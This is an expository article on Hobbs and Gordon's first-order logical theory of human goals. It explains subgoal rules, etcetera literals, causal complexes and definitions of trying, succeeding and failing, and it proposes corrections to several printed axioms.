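# Formal Representation of Human Goals and Intentions for Machine Inference

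## What a formal theory of goals is for

A formal theory of goals is a set of rules about wanting, planning, trying, succeeding and failing, written in a notation precise enough for a computer to draw conclusions from them. Researchers in artificial intelligence write such theories so that a machine can infer people's goals from what they do or say. In one of the largest efforts, Jerry Hobbs and Andrew Gordon of the University of Southern California published a logical theory of goals in 2010 and a much larger book on everyday psychology in 2017.

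Hobbs and Gordon's *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* gives the example of a student who studies for the final exam because she wants to pass a course. Someone who comes across her in the library the night before sees only a person turning pages, but will usually conclude that she wants to pass, that studying is one step in a plan, and that she would keep studying at home if the library closed. The observer also understands that she will have failed if she doesn't pass, whereas a classmate who only sat in on the lectures and gets no credit has not failed. People make these inferences so readily that they make them even about triangles moving around in a short film, as Gordon and Hobbs (2017) describe in *Commonsense Psychology and Psychology*.

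To reach the observer's conclusion, a machine needs to know that studying tends to improve exam results and that exam results decide who passes. It also needs a rule that, roughly, a person who wants an outcome and believes some action will bring it about tends to want the action too. It has to apply that rule backwards, from the action it observes to the outcome that would explain it. It must also be ready to withdraw its conclusion, because the student may be studying out of love for the subject or because her parents are watching. In Hobbs and Gordon's theory, an agent uses the same causal rules both to plan and to infer the goals and plans of other agents.

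### Three projects with one name

People use the term "theory of goals" for three rather different projects, and it is easy to criticise one for not doing what another is meant to do.

An *inferential theory* describes the conclusions people draw about their own goals and other people's. It is correct if ordinary, competent people would draw those conclusions. A *theory of rational agency* specifies how an agent ought to manage its goals. For example, *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, a 2002 proposal for programming software agents, has an axiom that no single goal may contradict itself, though two goals may conflict with each other. This is a design decision, so a survey of what people believe about goals would not overturn it. A *cognitive model* describes what happens in human minds when goals affect behaviour, and experiments determine whether it is correct.

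The questions a formal theory of goals should answer depend on its purpose. Suppose a student studies hard for an exam and then spends the whole night before it out drinking. Hobbs and Gordon, who mention this case, find it enough to say that she may be trying to achieve two conflicting goals, since that is how people would describe her. Someone designing a rational agent would want to know which goal she should have dropped, while a psychologist would want to know why she chose to go drinking.

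Hobbs and Gordon aim at the inferential theory. They care less about how people actually think than about "the way people think they think". They call this everyday theory commonsense psychology. It consists of the beliefs about beliefs, goals, plans and emotions that people use to explain behaviour. Philosophers more often call it "folk psychology", and psychologists prefer "theory of mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* notes that "theory of mind" can mean either the ability to read minds or the theory that supposedly underlies that ability.

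The main reason to formalise the everyday theory of psychology rather than a scientific one is cooperation. Hobbs and Gordon (2005), in *Toward a Large-scale Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology for Metacognition*, argue that systems which work with people need models that they can align with those of their users. When a student tells a study assistant that she is trying to pass, she means "trying" in the everyday sense, and a system that gives the word a technical meaning will misunderstand her. Hobbs told Dawson (2017), in *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans*, that the main question for him was how people use commonsense knowledge to interpret language. The everyday theory also covers things that no model of the brain could. Gordon and Hobbs (2017), in *Commonsense Psychology and Computers*, observe that people apply it to governments and corporations, and people easily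 understand the statement that General Motors wants to sell cars.

A drawback of this choice is that the everyday theory may be wrong about people. According to the bookseller Akademika (2025), a recent Cambridge University Press critique of commonsense theorizing argues that the standard belief-desire picture is only partly valid and that ordinary people are mistaken about what types of mental state they have. If so, an inferential theory could still describe the everyday view accurately, but its uses would be limited. For example, a machine using the theory could understand what the student means by her words and still mispredict what she does the night before the exam.

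It is also unclear how far the inferential theory differs from a theory of rational agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in 1987 that ordinary people can predict each other only by assuming that others are rational and act to satisfy their desires in light of their beliefs. If so, a good theory of rational agency would also serve as a theory of everyday inference. An essay on Minds Online recounts this proposal and challenges existing views of how people ascribe goals. The example of the drinking student suggests that the two theories overlap largely but not completely, since observers easily understand her even though her two projects undermine each other.

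### The logical tools

Hobbs and Gordon write their rules in *first-order logic*, the standard language for stating general facts about individual things and the relations between them. It has names for individuals, predicates for properties and relations, connectives such as "and", "not" and "if", and two quantifiers, "for every" and "there is". One possible rule is that, for every person x and every course y, if x studies for the final exam in y, then x passes y. Given this rule and the fact that Ann studied for the logic final, a program can prove mechanically that Ann passes logic. Davis (2017) explains a known limit of this method in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a survey of the field. A suitable program will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the axioms, but it may search forever if the conclusion doesn't follow.

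The rule about Ann is also false, because people often study and fail. Studying only normally leads to passing, and a rule like this, which generally holds but can fail in particular cases, is called a *defeasible rule*. Ordinary first-order logic cannot handle such exceptions because it is monotonic, meaning that once a conclusion follows from some facts, it still follows when more facts are added. Learning that Ann slept through the exam should cancel the conclusion that she passed, but in a monotonic logic nothing can cancel it. Logicians have invented many non-monotonic systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. Hobbs and Gordon add an extra condition to each defeasible rule, called an *etcetera literal*, which stands for everything else that must be true for the conclusion to follow (she turns up, she is awake, the exam covers what she read). The rule then applies only where it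 is reasonable to assume that condition.

*Abduction* is reasoning from an observation to an assumption that would explain it. In Davis's example, someone sees puddles all over the street and infers that it rained. The inference is useful but can be wrong, since a burst water main also makes puddles. Inferring the student's goal from her studying works the same way. If she wanted to pass and believed that studying would help, that would explain why she is in the library, but so would preparing to tutor a friend. Abduction therefore needs some way to rank rival explanations. Hobbs and Gordon assume that a system running their axioms will use weighted abduction, which assigns each assumption a penalty and prefers the explanation with the lowest total penalty.

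Many theories of rational agency rely instead on *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might be. In these theories, a person believes whatever is true in every world compatible with what she takes to be the case, and has as a goal whatever is true in every world where she gets what she wants. An "accessibility relation" picks out the relevant worlds. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) applies this idea to possible futures. Each goal has its own accessibility relation, and the agent ranks its goals by priority. If a drone wants to reach its destination, the relation for that goal picks out the futures in which it gets there.

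Hobbs and Gordon describe goals in terms of eventualities instead of possible worlds. Eventualities are states and events that can be named in the logic whether or not they occur. The student's passing the course is an eventuality even before she sits the exam, and her wanting to pass is a relation between her and that eventuality. Her wanting to pass is also an eventuality, so a rule can include its cause.

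These tools do not settle how much a logical theory implies about the system that uses it, and Davis distinguishes three possible claims. The strongest is that a program or a mind works by proving things from the axioms. A weaker one is that it uses the same concepts but reasons with them in some other way. The weakest is that the axioms describe what the reasoner knows, however that knowledge is stored or used. Hobbs and Gordon assume weighted abduction, which suggests the strongest claim for a machine. They disclaim any account of the mechanism in human minds, so evidence that brains do not prove theorems does not count against their theory.

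### How the project chose its concepts

Anyone formalising everyday psychology has to decide what to include. Hobbs and Gordon based this decision on two bodies of evidence so that it would not depend on their own sense of what was interesting.

Gordon collected 372 strategies from ten domains, including politics, warfare, personal relationships and artistic performance. *Coverage and Competency in Formal Theories* (Gordon and Hobbs, 2003) describes one from a concert pianist, who memorised difficult passages by watching the movement of the hands instead of attending to the feel of the keys, and then watched the hands again during the concert. Without the piano and the hands, the strategy is psychological: it involves a focus of attention, an observed performance, an expected pattern of perception and an intention to memorise. Gordon wrote out all the strategies in this form, using 8,844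 concepts, and merging the synonyms reduced these to 988.

Gordon then sorted the 988 concepts into 48 areas. *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology*, by Hobbs and Gordon, reports that 30 of these areas, with 635 concepts, concerned commonsense psychology. So nearly two thirds of the concepts for describing strategies are about minds, even though the collection of strategies includes warfare.

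The strategies gave uneven results, though. For memory they yielded just three concepts: memorising something, retrieving it, and the cue that triggers retrieval. Anyone who has forgotten an appointment knows that there is more to it. The second body of evidence was therefore English. For each area the team

- wrote down sentences that express its concepts,
- searched dictionaries and thesauri for related words and phrases,
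- turned the results into search patterns and ran them over twentieth-century books from Project Gutenberg,
- sorted the sentences they found, by hand, into groups with the same meaning.

The number of memory concepts rose from three to twelve, including reminding, repression and the failure to remember a plan at its appointed time. The new groups replaced the old lists, so the total could fall even where a single area grew. The total came to 528, though Gordon's *The Commonsense Psychology Resource Page* gives 529 tags for the language patterns. The central cluster of goal concepts had 27 members, all kinds of goal. One is the knowledge goal, the wish to know something, which words such as "curious" and "nosiness" express.

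Hobbs and Gordon report a check on the search patterns in four areas. The patterns found 82% of the relevant expressions in the text, and 95% of what they found was correct. This is good evidence that the team could recognise talk about minds, but weaker evidence that 528 is the right list, because the last step was a matter of judgement. For instance, the team treated "repression" and "suppression" of a memory as the same thing because no axioms were likely to use the difference any time soon. The list also reflects distinctions that English makes, and a study of another language might have produced some different ones.

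Writing the axioms took much longer. The project began in 2002, and by 2005 Hobbs and Gordon had finished 14 of the 30 theories they planned. They drafted the psychological theories first, then went back to axiomatise the non-psychological notions those drafts relied on, such as causality for goals and plans, and time for scheduling (Hobbs 2023, *Encoding Commonsense Knowledge*). The resulting book, *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, appeared in September 2017 and has about 1,400 axioms in 29 psychological theories and 16 background theories.

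Most of these axioms narrow down what a predicate can mean, without defining it, by stating many necessary and many sufficient conditions for it. The book's *Introduction* (2017) to the background theories rejects building everything up from a few primitive concepts, as Euclid did, because the most basic everyday concepts have no exact definition. The axioms treat "cause" this way. "Try" is easier to define, and the 2010 paper does so.

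### Coverage and competency

Hobbs and Gordon's method treats coverage and competency as separate problems. A theory has *coverage* if it includes the concepts that people use in a domain, and *competency* if its rules support the inferences that people make with those concepts. A theory that contains the predicates "goal", "study" and "fail" covers the student's case. It is competent in that case only if a program can use it to infer from her studying that she wants to pass, and from her wanting and trying to pass what would count as failure. A list of 528 predicates with no rules has excellent coverage but supports no inferences. A theory of exam preparation may support many inferences and still lack a predicate for regret.

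The field has traditionally put competency first and left breadth to others, according to the book's chapter *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology* (2017). Davis had defended that order in 1998, proposing that researchers work on small, self-contained "microworlds" and judge a theory by whether it answers questions that people can answer. This approach is attractive because researchers can tell whether a theory works. Gordon and Hobbs reply that theories built this way are hard to extend and combine, since each author picks concepts to suit one problem. They prefer to settle the list of concepts from data before writing rules for it.

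The reply is persuasive about integration. A theory of goals will not combine with a theory of planning that uses a different notion of cause, and a common list makes such clashes visible early. But separating coverage from competency also made it possible to postpone the harder test, competency. In 2005 Hobbs and Gordon listed validating both as their second future task, after completing the remaining sixteen theories, and they hoped to do it by deriving formal proofs of human strategies. The coverage work has meanwhile been used to test machines. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) takes nine categories, including goals, from the 48 areas and builds test questions around them.

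The theory's small size is the other reason for caution about competency. Hobbs told Dawson that a computer would need something like 10 million axioms to mimic human intelligence, and that if people carefully wrote the first 10,000 by hand, a machine would have enough models to learn the rest automatically. The book's 1,400 axioms are about a seventh of those 10,000. The example of the student in the library needs only a handful of rules about goals, causes and attempts, plus some facts about exams.

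## Goals and subgoals written as logical rules

The central rule in the Hobbs-Gordon axioms is that a person who wants an outcome also wants the means to it. The rule has to refer to outcomes that may never happen and to causal links that may exist only in the person's mind, so Hobbs and Gordon first need a notation for both.

### Naming things that may never happen

In ordinary first-order logic, writing `pass(Ann, logic)` asserts that Ann passes her logic course, so the formula can't describe a pass she merely hopes for. *Eventualities and Their Structure*, one of the background chapters to the theory, deals with this by giving each predicate a partner marked with a prime. `pass'(e, Ann, logic)` means that e is the eventuality of Ann's passing logic, whether or not she ever does. Adding `Rexist(e)`, short for "really exists", asserts that she does. In general, `p(x)` is true exactly when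 there is an e for which both `p'(e, x)` and `Rexist(e)` are true.

The formula `goal(e, Ann)` means that Ann has e as a goal, and `goal'(g, e, Ann)` names her wanting e as g. If Ann wants to pass and then fails, her wanting (g) really exists, but her passing (e) doesn't.

The philosopher Donald Davidson is usually credited with treating events as things, in 1967, and the linguist Emmon Bach introduced the word "eventuality" in 1981 to cover states as well. Hobbs and Gordon divide eventualities more finely than Davidson did. If John is running, he is also going somewhere, and they treat the running and the going as different eventualities. They have to, because beliefs in their theory are about eventualities, and Mary may believe that John is going without believing that he is running. The predicate `gen`, for "generates", connects the two when John's going occurs by virtue of his running.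 Goals must be divided just as finely, because Ann can want to pass the course without wanting to scrape through with the lowest passing mark, even if that is how she passes.

Ann's goal is also more general than any particular event. An A in June or a C at the resit would satisfy it. Hobbs and Gordon therefore normally treat a goal as an eventuality type, which many individual events (its instances, or "tokens") could satisfy. *Substitution, Typical Elements, and Instances* (2023) explains how to form such a type using a placeholder, the "typical element" of some set. Replacing the placeholder throughout with a real member of the set gives an instance. Whatever is true of the typical element is true of every member. The chapter uses this to distinguish "the men ran", which is about each man, from "the men met", which is about the set, because no man can meet by himself.

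### Causes and everything else that has to be in place

When someone turns on a light, people say that flipping the switch caused it to come on, although the bulb also had to be intact, the wiring sound and the power on. *Causality* (2023) calls the whole collection a "causal complex". If everything in a causal complex holds, the effect always holds too. If any member is removed, the rest is no longer a causal complex for that effect. The cause is whatever part of the complex people can't normally take for granted, which here is the flip of the switch. Knowing that the cause occurred supports only a defeasible conclusion about the effect, because somebody might have cut the power.

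A common alternative is to ask whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. *Causality* tests this against the film *Gosford Park*, in which a woman who knows that her son is about to kill his father poisons the father first. The son then stabs a man who is already dead. The father would have died even without the poison, so by this test the poison didn't kill him. A causal complex for the death includes only the conditions that actually led to it, which excludes the stabbing. Without the poison, the remaining conditions would not have produced the death, so the poison counts as a cause.

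Members of a causal complex other than the cause *enable* the effect. In its strict form, `enable(e1, e2)` requires e1 to belong to every causal complex for e2. For example, Ann could pass in several ways, but all of them require her to be enrolled. The distinction between causes and enabling conditions isn't entirely stable, though. *Causality* points out that gravity is the cause of a desk staying on the floor, even though everyone takes it for granted.

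### The subgoal rule, stage by stage

Hobbs and Gordon reach their rule through a series of drafts. In the simplest draft, a person who has a goal also wants anything that causes it:

```
goal(end, a) ∧ cause(means, end)  →  goal(means, a)
```

Here a is the agent, ∧ is "and", and the arrow is "if ... then". Descriptive names replace the numbered variables of the original.

This draft goes wrong when people don't know the causal facts. If a free revision class would get Ann through the exam but she has never heard of it, she doesn't want to attend. It also leaves out people who are mistaken about the facts. If Ann believes that sleeping with the textbook under her pillow will help, she will want to sleep on it. The next draft therefore requires only that the agent believe in the causal link:

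```
goal(end, a) ∧ cause'(link, means, end) ∧ believe(a, link)  →  goal(means, a)
```

The primed predicate names the link without asserting it, so the link can be false.

Under this draft Ann wants to pass and wants to study, but nothing connects the two wants. Hobbs and Gordon go on to name the wants themselves and add that wanting the end causes wanting the means. A program can then answer the question "Why does she want to study?" with "Because she wants to pass". Ann's belief that studying works also belongs to the causal complex for her wanting to study, but people wouldn't normally call it the cause. Hobbs and Gordon then label the means a subgoal of the end and add an etcetera literal, since people often don't adopt a means that they believe in. The finished rule, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", is:

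```
∀ a, link, means, end, wantEnd:
    goal'(wantEnd, end, a) ∧ cause'(link, means, end)
    ∧ believe(a, link) ∧ etc(a, link, means, end, wantEnd)
  →
    ∃ wantMeans: goal'(wantMeans, means, a)
    ∧ cause(wantEnd, wantMeans) ∧ subgoal(means, end, a)
```

If an agent wants an end and believes that some means would cause it, then wanting the end normally causes the agent to want the means as a subgoal.

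The published axioms abbreviate the etcetera literal to `(etc)`, but *Defeasibility* (2023) warns against giving them to a theorem-prover in that form. Each rule needs its own literal. Birds normally fly and normally have two legs, but the exceptions differ, and a program with one shared literal could assume it for one rule and then apply it in the other. The literal also takes all the rule's general variables as arguments, so in the subgoal rule it can hold for Ann and studying but fail for Ann and bribery.

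Suppose a program is given the facts that Ann wants to pass logic and that she believes studying for the final would cause her to pass. It assumes the etcetera literal for this combination and infers that her wanting to pass causes her to want to study. Because causes normally produce their effects, it then infers that she wants to study. Both steps are defeasible, so an exception could block either one. The program can then apply the rule again. If Ann believes that going to the library would cause her to study, she will normally want to go to the library. The chain has to end in actions Ann can do directly, such as walking there, or in events that will happen without her, such as the university holding the exam.

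Hobbs and Gordon also define what makes one goal a subgoal of another. The agent must have both goals and must believe that the subgoal belongs to some causal complex for the higher goal. The 2010 version of this axiom contains a misprint that puts the higher goal in its own causal complex. Hobbs and Gordon's *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals* (2014) puts the subgoal there instead.

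Both versions share a more serious problem, which neither paper discusses. The finished rule mentions Ann's wanting in its conditions but doesn't require that the wanting really exist. Its conclusion, however, contains an unprimed `subgoal`, which implies that she really has the goal. Suppose Ann believes that dropping a lit match would burn down the library. The logic covers merely possible eventualities, including Ann's wanting the library to burn down. The rule then makes dropping the match her subgoal, which implies that she actually wants the fire. The etcetera literal could block the inference, but it is better to fix the rule by adding the missing condition, `Rexist(wantEnd)`, on the left of the arrow.

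### Planning forwards and reading backwards

The rule uses `cause` twice, in opposite directions. Studying causes passing, while wanting to pass causes wanting to study. Hobbs and Gordon say that the goal predicate reverses causality. A planner needs this reversal because it starts from a future outcome and has to work back to an action it can take now.

STRIPS, the planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, became the standard model for this kind of planning in artificial intelligence. A STRIPS operator has preconditions, a body, and lists of the states it adds and deletes. Hobbs and Gordon match the preconditions to enabling conditions, the body to the cause, and the added and deleted states to the effect. For Ann's final exam, enrolment is a precondition, writing the answers is the body, and a pass is an added state.

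In 2005 Hobbs and Gordon described wanting a cause as defeasible, because there may be several ways to reach a goal, but they didn't qualify wanting an enabling condition in this way. The difference makes sense if the agent needs the enabling condition whichever way it chooses. Even so, the rule for enabling conditions seems to need an etcetera literal too. A patient with flu wants to recover, and nobody can recover without first being ill, but the patient doesn't want to be ill. Neither the 2005 paper nor the 2010 one considers such a case. The 2010 paper mentions only that a similar series of axioms is possible for enablement.

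A program infers someone else's goals by applying the same rule backwards. It has to find candidate goals in its own causal knowledge and assume that Ann has the same beliefs, but that assumption can be wrong. If she is studying a chapter that isn't on the exam, an observer who knows the syllabus can explain this only by assuming she believes it is. The rule allows for false beliefs because it refers to what the agent believes, not to the facts.

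An observer can sometimes infer a person's goals from the group they belong to, without the chain of reasoning. Hobbs and Gordon borrow the idea of a "goal theme", a set of goals that goes with membership in a group, from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson (1977). For example, someone who meets an enemy soldier knows at once that the soldier wants to kill him. Similarly, knowing that Ann is enrolled is some reason to think that she wants to pass.

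### What the etcetera literal prevents

Hobbs and Gordon justify the literal briefly, saying that there may be many ways to reach a goal and that the agent's free choice among them is a mystery. They don't work out what would happen without it. Suppose Ann believes that studying, bribing the examiner and stealing the exam paper would each get her through the exam. Without the literal, all three satisfy the rule's conditions, so she wants to do all three. Applying the rule again, she wants to raise money for the bribe by every method that she thinks would work. This produces no contradiction that would alert the programmer, because the theory lets people have conflicting goals.

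The consequences are worse for an observer, because in a monotonic logic "if A then B" also implies "if not B then not A". An observer who knows that Ann doesn't want to bribe anyone, and that she believes a bribe would work, could therefore prove that she doesn't want to pass. With the literal in place, the observer can conclude only that something unstated keeps her from choosing bribery as a means, which is true.

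The literal doesn't explain why Ann studies and doesn't bribe. Weighted abduction can only assume the literal, never prove it, so somebody has to give the assumption a lower cost or a higher probability for studying than for bribery. In 2005, Hobbs and Gordon partly explained what lies behind the assumption. They describe an agent as having many "plans in waiting", which are just beliefs about what would lead to what, and deciding as adopting something as a goal. For Ann, bribery remains a plan in waiting. This is a reasonable description of choosing, but it doesn't let a program predict which plan she will choose.

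Hobbs and Gordon make the subgoal relation transitive without exception, so a subgoal of a goal's subgoal is always a subgoal of that goal. This rule seems to lack an etcetera literal that it needs, since causation is only normally transitive in their theory. *Causality* borrows an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham in which making a car lighter makes it faster, and taking out the engine makes it lighter but not faster. Suppose a driver wants a faster car and so wants a lighter one. If the subgoal rule makes removing the engine a subgoal of lightness, transitivity makes it a subgoal of speed, and the driver must believe that removing the engine is part of some way to go faster. To avoid this, the subgoal rule's etcetera literal has to fail at the step from lightness to removing the engine. But that literal's arguments don't include speed, and removing the engine is a good way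 to lighten the car for someone who only wants to tow it.

### Kinds of goal

The same machinery gives definitions for the varieties of goal that the project found in English. Hobbs and Gordon define a knowledge goal like this:

```
knowledgeGoal(e, a)  ↔  ∃ e1: goal(e1, a) ∧ know'(e1, a, e)
```

The double arrow means "exactly when", and the agent wants e1, her own knowledge of e. Such goals are important because most actions require some knowledge. For example, Ann can't sit the exam unless she knows where it is.

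The definition fits some kinds of curiosity better than others. After an exam, Ann wants to know whether she passed. If e is her passing, her goal under the axiom is to know *that* she passed, which she can achieve only if she did pass, since knowledge has to be true. Someone merely curious would be satisfied with either answer. The natural fix is to make the goal a disjunction, in which Ann knows that she passed or knows that she didn't. Hobbs and Gordon treat disjunctions and negations of eventualities as eventualities too, so they could express this fix in their existing notation.

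For goals with deadlines, they use their theory of time, in which `atTime(e, t)` means that e occurs at time t. They report that this lets them define goals to achieve something by a certain time, goals to keep a situation as it is, and goals that nobody ever achieves. The 2010 paper doesn't print these definitions, but the general form is easy to see. If Ann has to pass by the end of June, her goal is to pass at some time t no later than the end of June. Hobbs and Gordon also defined "slack" in 2005 as the time between the expected completion of a task and its deadline, which covers remarks such as "we have plenty of time".

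They say they can also define conflicting goals. *Causality* has a suitable predicate, `prevent(e1, e2)`, which is true when e1 causes e2 not to happen. Two of Ann's goals would conflict if achieving one would prevent the other, as a night of drinking might prevent a student from passing. A stricter definition would require that the two could never occur together. The weaker definition is closer to how people talk, because the student who goes drinking might still pass, and her friends would still say her goals conflict.

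### Goals that belong to groups

In this theory, an agent is anything people regard as able to start a chain of causes. *Causality* includes robots, higher animals, organisations and ghosts. A set of agents can also have a goal, so Hobbs and Gordon describe two people who want to start a car by pushing it to the top of a hill, letting it roll down and popping the clutch. Their joint plan ultimately divides into one person pushing the back, the other pushing the door frame, and the car rolling downhill, which neither of them has to do.

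Hobbs and Gordon define a shared goal as a goal of a set whose members mutually believe that the set has it. Mutual belief implies that each member believes this, and that the members mutually believe that they mutually believe it. Hobbs and Gordon then conclude that each member has the goal individually, because a separate rule about self-knowledge holds that anyone who believes he has a goal normally does have it.

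The conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the printed axioms. Call the two people with the car Ben and Cara. Their shared goal implies that Ben believes *the pair* wants the car to start. The self-knowledge rule applies only when the same agent holds both the belief and the goal, so Ben would have to believe that *Ben* wants the car to start. Applying the rule to the pair shows at most that the pair has the goal, which was already assumed. Typical elements don't help either, because the definition attributes the goal to the set itself, as in "the men met".

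An extra axiom would close the gap: if a group has a goal and a member believes that it does, then normally the member has that goal too. The axiom needs "normally" because everyone on an assembly line at General Motors may know that the company wants to sell cars, but some of them may care only about their wages. Hobbs and Gordon avoided the problem in 2005 by making each member's own goal part of the definition of a shared goal. That version looks better because it needs no extra inference, and the company can still have the goal of selling cars even if some workers don't share it.

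### The functions of objects and organisations

Goals can also describe what things are for. A car exists to move people around, and its steering wheel contributes by controlling its direction. Hobbs and Gordon call a behaviour of a composite thing its functionality if some possible agent, if it existed, would have that behaviour as a goal. A component's functionality is any property or behaviour of the component that belongs to a causal complex for the behaviour of the whole. (The axiom as printed in 2010 makes the component's behaviour part of a causal complex for itself, but the intended meaning is clear from the accompanying prose.) The same analysis fits a car company, where manufacturing and marketing divisions serve the goal of selling cars.

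The definition requires only a possible agent, so it also covers natural objects. Hobbs and Gordon give a tree the "goal" of growing and reproducing, and even a volcano the "goal" of erupting, so that one can ask what each part contributes to that goal. They accept that almost any composite thing will have some functionality under this definition.

Such a broad notion of functionality causes a problem for their definition of "intact". A thing is intact if none of its components has a property that would stop the component from fulfilling its functionality, and the axiom covers every functionality that the thing has. If an agent wants a certain car to rust, then rusting is one of the car's functionalities, and corroding is a functionality of its body panels. If the manufacturer galvanised the panels, the zinc stops them from corroding, so the car isn't intact even when it is in perfect condition.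 Hobbs and Gordon don't discuss this case. The simplest fix would be to define "intact" relative to a particular functionality, normally the one that the car's makers or users want.

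## Trying, succeeding and failing

An observer can often see what people are trying to do, but not what they want. Hobbs and Gordon define trying as carrying out a subgoal because it is a subgoal. They define success and failure by the outcome of the attempt.

### The definition of trying

In the notation of the subgoal rule, with descriptive names for the variables, the definition is:

```
try'(attempt, a, end)  ↔
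    ∃ means, wantMeans, act, doing:
    goal(end, a) ∧ subgoal'(wantMeans, means, end, a)
    ∧ instanceOf(act, means) ∧ agentOf(a, act)
    ∧ Rexist'(doing, act) ∧ cause(wantMeans, doing)
    ∧ gen(attempt, doing)
```

Suppose Ann wants to pass logic (`end`) and has studying for the final as a subgoal (`means`). Her studying on Tuesday evening is `act`, one instance of studying for the final, and `doing` is the fact that it takes place. Ann is trying to pass if having the subgoal causes her to study. If she studies only because her parents are watching, she isn't trying to pass, even though she wants to pass and believes that studying would help.

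The last condition connects the attempt to the action. Hobbs and Gordon explain that the action constitutes the attempt, just as John's running constitutes his going somewhere. By their account of `gen`, that should be `gen(doing, attempt)`, but the printed axiom reverses the arguments. The definition seems to need both orders, because the printed one ensures that a real attempt always includes a real action, while the other makes doing the action for the right reason enough for an attempt to exist.

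Hobbs and Gordon use the example of Pat, who wants to meet Chris, to show why the definition must include the agent's reasons. Pat drives to the grocery store, where Chris happens to be shopping. His drive belongs to a causal complex for their meeting, but nobody would say he was trying to meet Chris, because he didn't know Chris was there. The subgoal condition alone excludes this case, since Pat doesn't see the drive as a means to the meeting. The definition also needs its causal condition, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose Pat knows that Chris shops there every morning and plans to go one morning to meet him. Before he does, he runs out of milk and drives to the store thinking only about that. He has the subgoal of driving to the store and achieves it, but the subgoal doesn't cause him to go, so he still isn't trying to meet Chris.

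Hobbs and Gordon also say that, by this definition, anyone who tries to bring something about performs an action in a causal complex for it. The attempt can still fail, because the rest of the complex may be missing. For example, Ann's studying belongs to a complex that also includes turning up for the exam, even if she doesn't turn up.

However, the claim doesn't hold for people with false beliefs. A rain dancer wants rain, believes that dancing helps to bring it, and dances for that reason. He satisfies every condition in the definition, and people would say that he is trying to bring rain. But his dance isn't part of any causal complex for rain. A subgoal depends only on what the agent believes about causes, so the claim needs the extra premise that the belief is true. Without this premise, a program that used the claim as a rule and learned that someone had tried to make it rain would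 conclude that something he did helps to cause rain.

The definition also counts some preparation as trying. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, discusses a man who buys a can of paint intending to paint his house. He is only preparing to paint it, not yet trying to. Under the Hobbs and Gordon definition he is already trying, because he has carried out a subgoal in order to paint the house.

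Ordinary usage partly supports them. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) imagine someone who promises a friend to try to climb Everest, trains, buys plane tickets, and then has to cancel because of a pandemic. It would be misleading for him to tell a stranger that he once tried to climb Everest, but if the friend asks whether he even tried, he can truthfully say that he did. The definition captures this permissive use of "try". To capture the stricter use, Ludwig counts only steps that are part of what the person intends, so putting paint on the walls counts as trying to paint the house, but carrying the cans home doesn't.

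### Success, failure and luck

The other two definitions build on the first:

```
succeed'(success, a, end)  ↔
    ∃ attempt, result, occurrence:
    try'(attempt, a, end) ∧ instanceOf(result, end)
    ∧ cause(attempt, result) ∧ Rexist'(occurrence, result)
    ∧ gen(success, occurrence)

fail(a, end)  ↔
    try(a, end) ∧ ¬∃ result: instanceOf(result, end) ∧ Rexist(result)
```

An agent succeeds if its attempt causes the goal to occur, and fails if it makes an attempt but the goal doesn't occur at all. The classmate who only sat in on the lectures hasn't failed, because she never tried to pass.

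An attempt can end in neither success nor failure. Hobbs and Gordon describe a student who studies for the final, gets a zero on it, and passes the course anyway because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. She passed, so she didn't fail, but she didn't succeed either, because her studying didn't cause the pass. They say she "lucked out". This matches how people talk, and a program that recorded only whether the goal occurred couldn't distinguish lucking out from succeeding.

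Hobbs and Gordon say that succeeding implies trying, but the printed axiom doesn't guarantee this. Their logic allows causal relations between eventualities that never occur, and the axiom doesn't require the attempt to occur. For example, a student might want to pass and know that studying would work, but never study. The attempt she didn't make would have caused her to pass. If the professor gives everyone an A, she could satisfy the conditions for success without having tried. Adding `Rexist(attempt)` would solve the problem, much as a similar condition repairs the subgoal rule.

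The definition of failure has a different weakness: it doesn't mention time. If Ann fails logic in May and passes the resit in August, then a real instance of her passing exists, so under the axiom she never failed, despite her result in May. The theory can deal with this by putting a date in the goal, so that Ann failed to pass in May but did not fail to pass eventually. That is a fair description of what happened, but the program has to work out that "Ann failed" refers to the dated goal. A program that treats whatever it can't prove as false would also conclude that Ann had failed as soon as she started studying, since she was already trying and there was no pass on record.

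Goldman and Lang (1993), in *Intentions in Time*, present a theory designed for goals with deadlines, such as a robot's goal of being at the train station, holding a cocktail, when its boss arrives. They say informally that an agent has failed if it keeps its intention after attempting to reach the goal. This test works well for Ann in June, when she has sat the exam and still intends to pass. It also gives an observer something to look for, because people who have failed often try again. But it works badly for people who give up. Goldman and Lang list a missed deadline as a reason for dropping an intention. A robot that arrives after its boss has left has surely failed, but if it therefore drops its intention, their test doesn't count this as failure.

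Another approach attaches success and failure to moments in time. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents the future as a branching tree in which each step is labelled with an event and whether it succeeded or failed. The formula `succeeded(e)` is true at a moment if event e has just succeeded, `failed(e)` is true if it has just failed, and `done(e)` is true in either case. In this system, it stays true that Ann failed in May, whatever happens in August.

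Rao and Georgeff also distinguish an event that fails from one that doesn't occur. A thief who robs a bank, a thief who tries and fails, and a thief who never tries leave the world in three different states, and the second may have to make new plans. But their logic takes these labels as given, without defining what makes an event a failure. It also treats every event that has been done as having either succeeded or failed, so it has no label for the student who lucked out. Hobbs and Gordon's definitions are more useful to an observer who has to work out which label applies.

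### When the wrong causal chain produces the right result

The definitions of `try` and `succeed` both require one thing to cause another, but neither restricts how. The philosopher Donald Davidson published a well-known example of this problem in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally, and few people would say he tried to drop his partner. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

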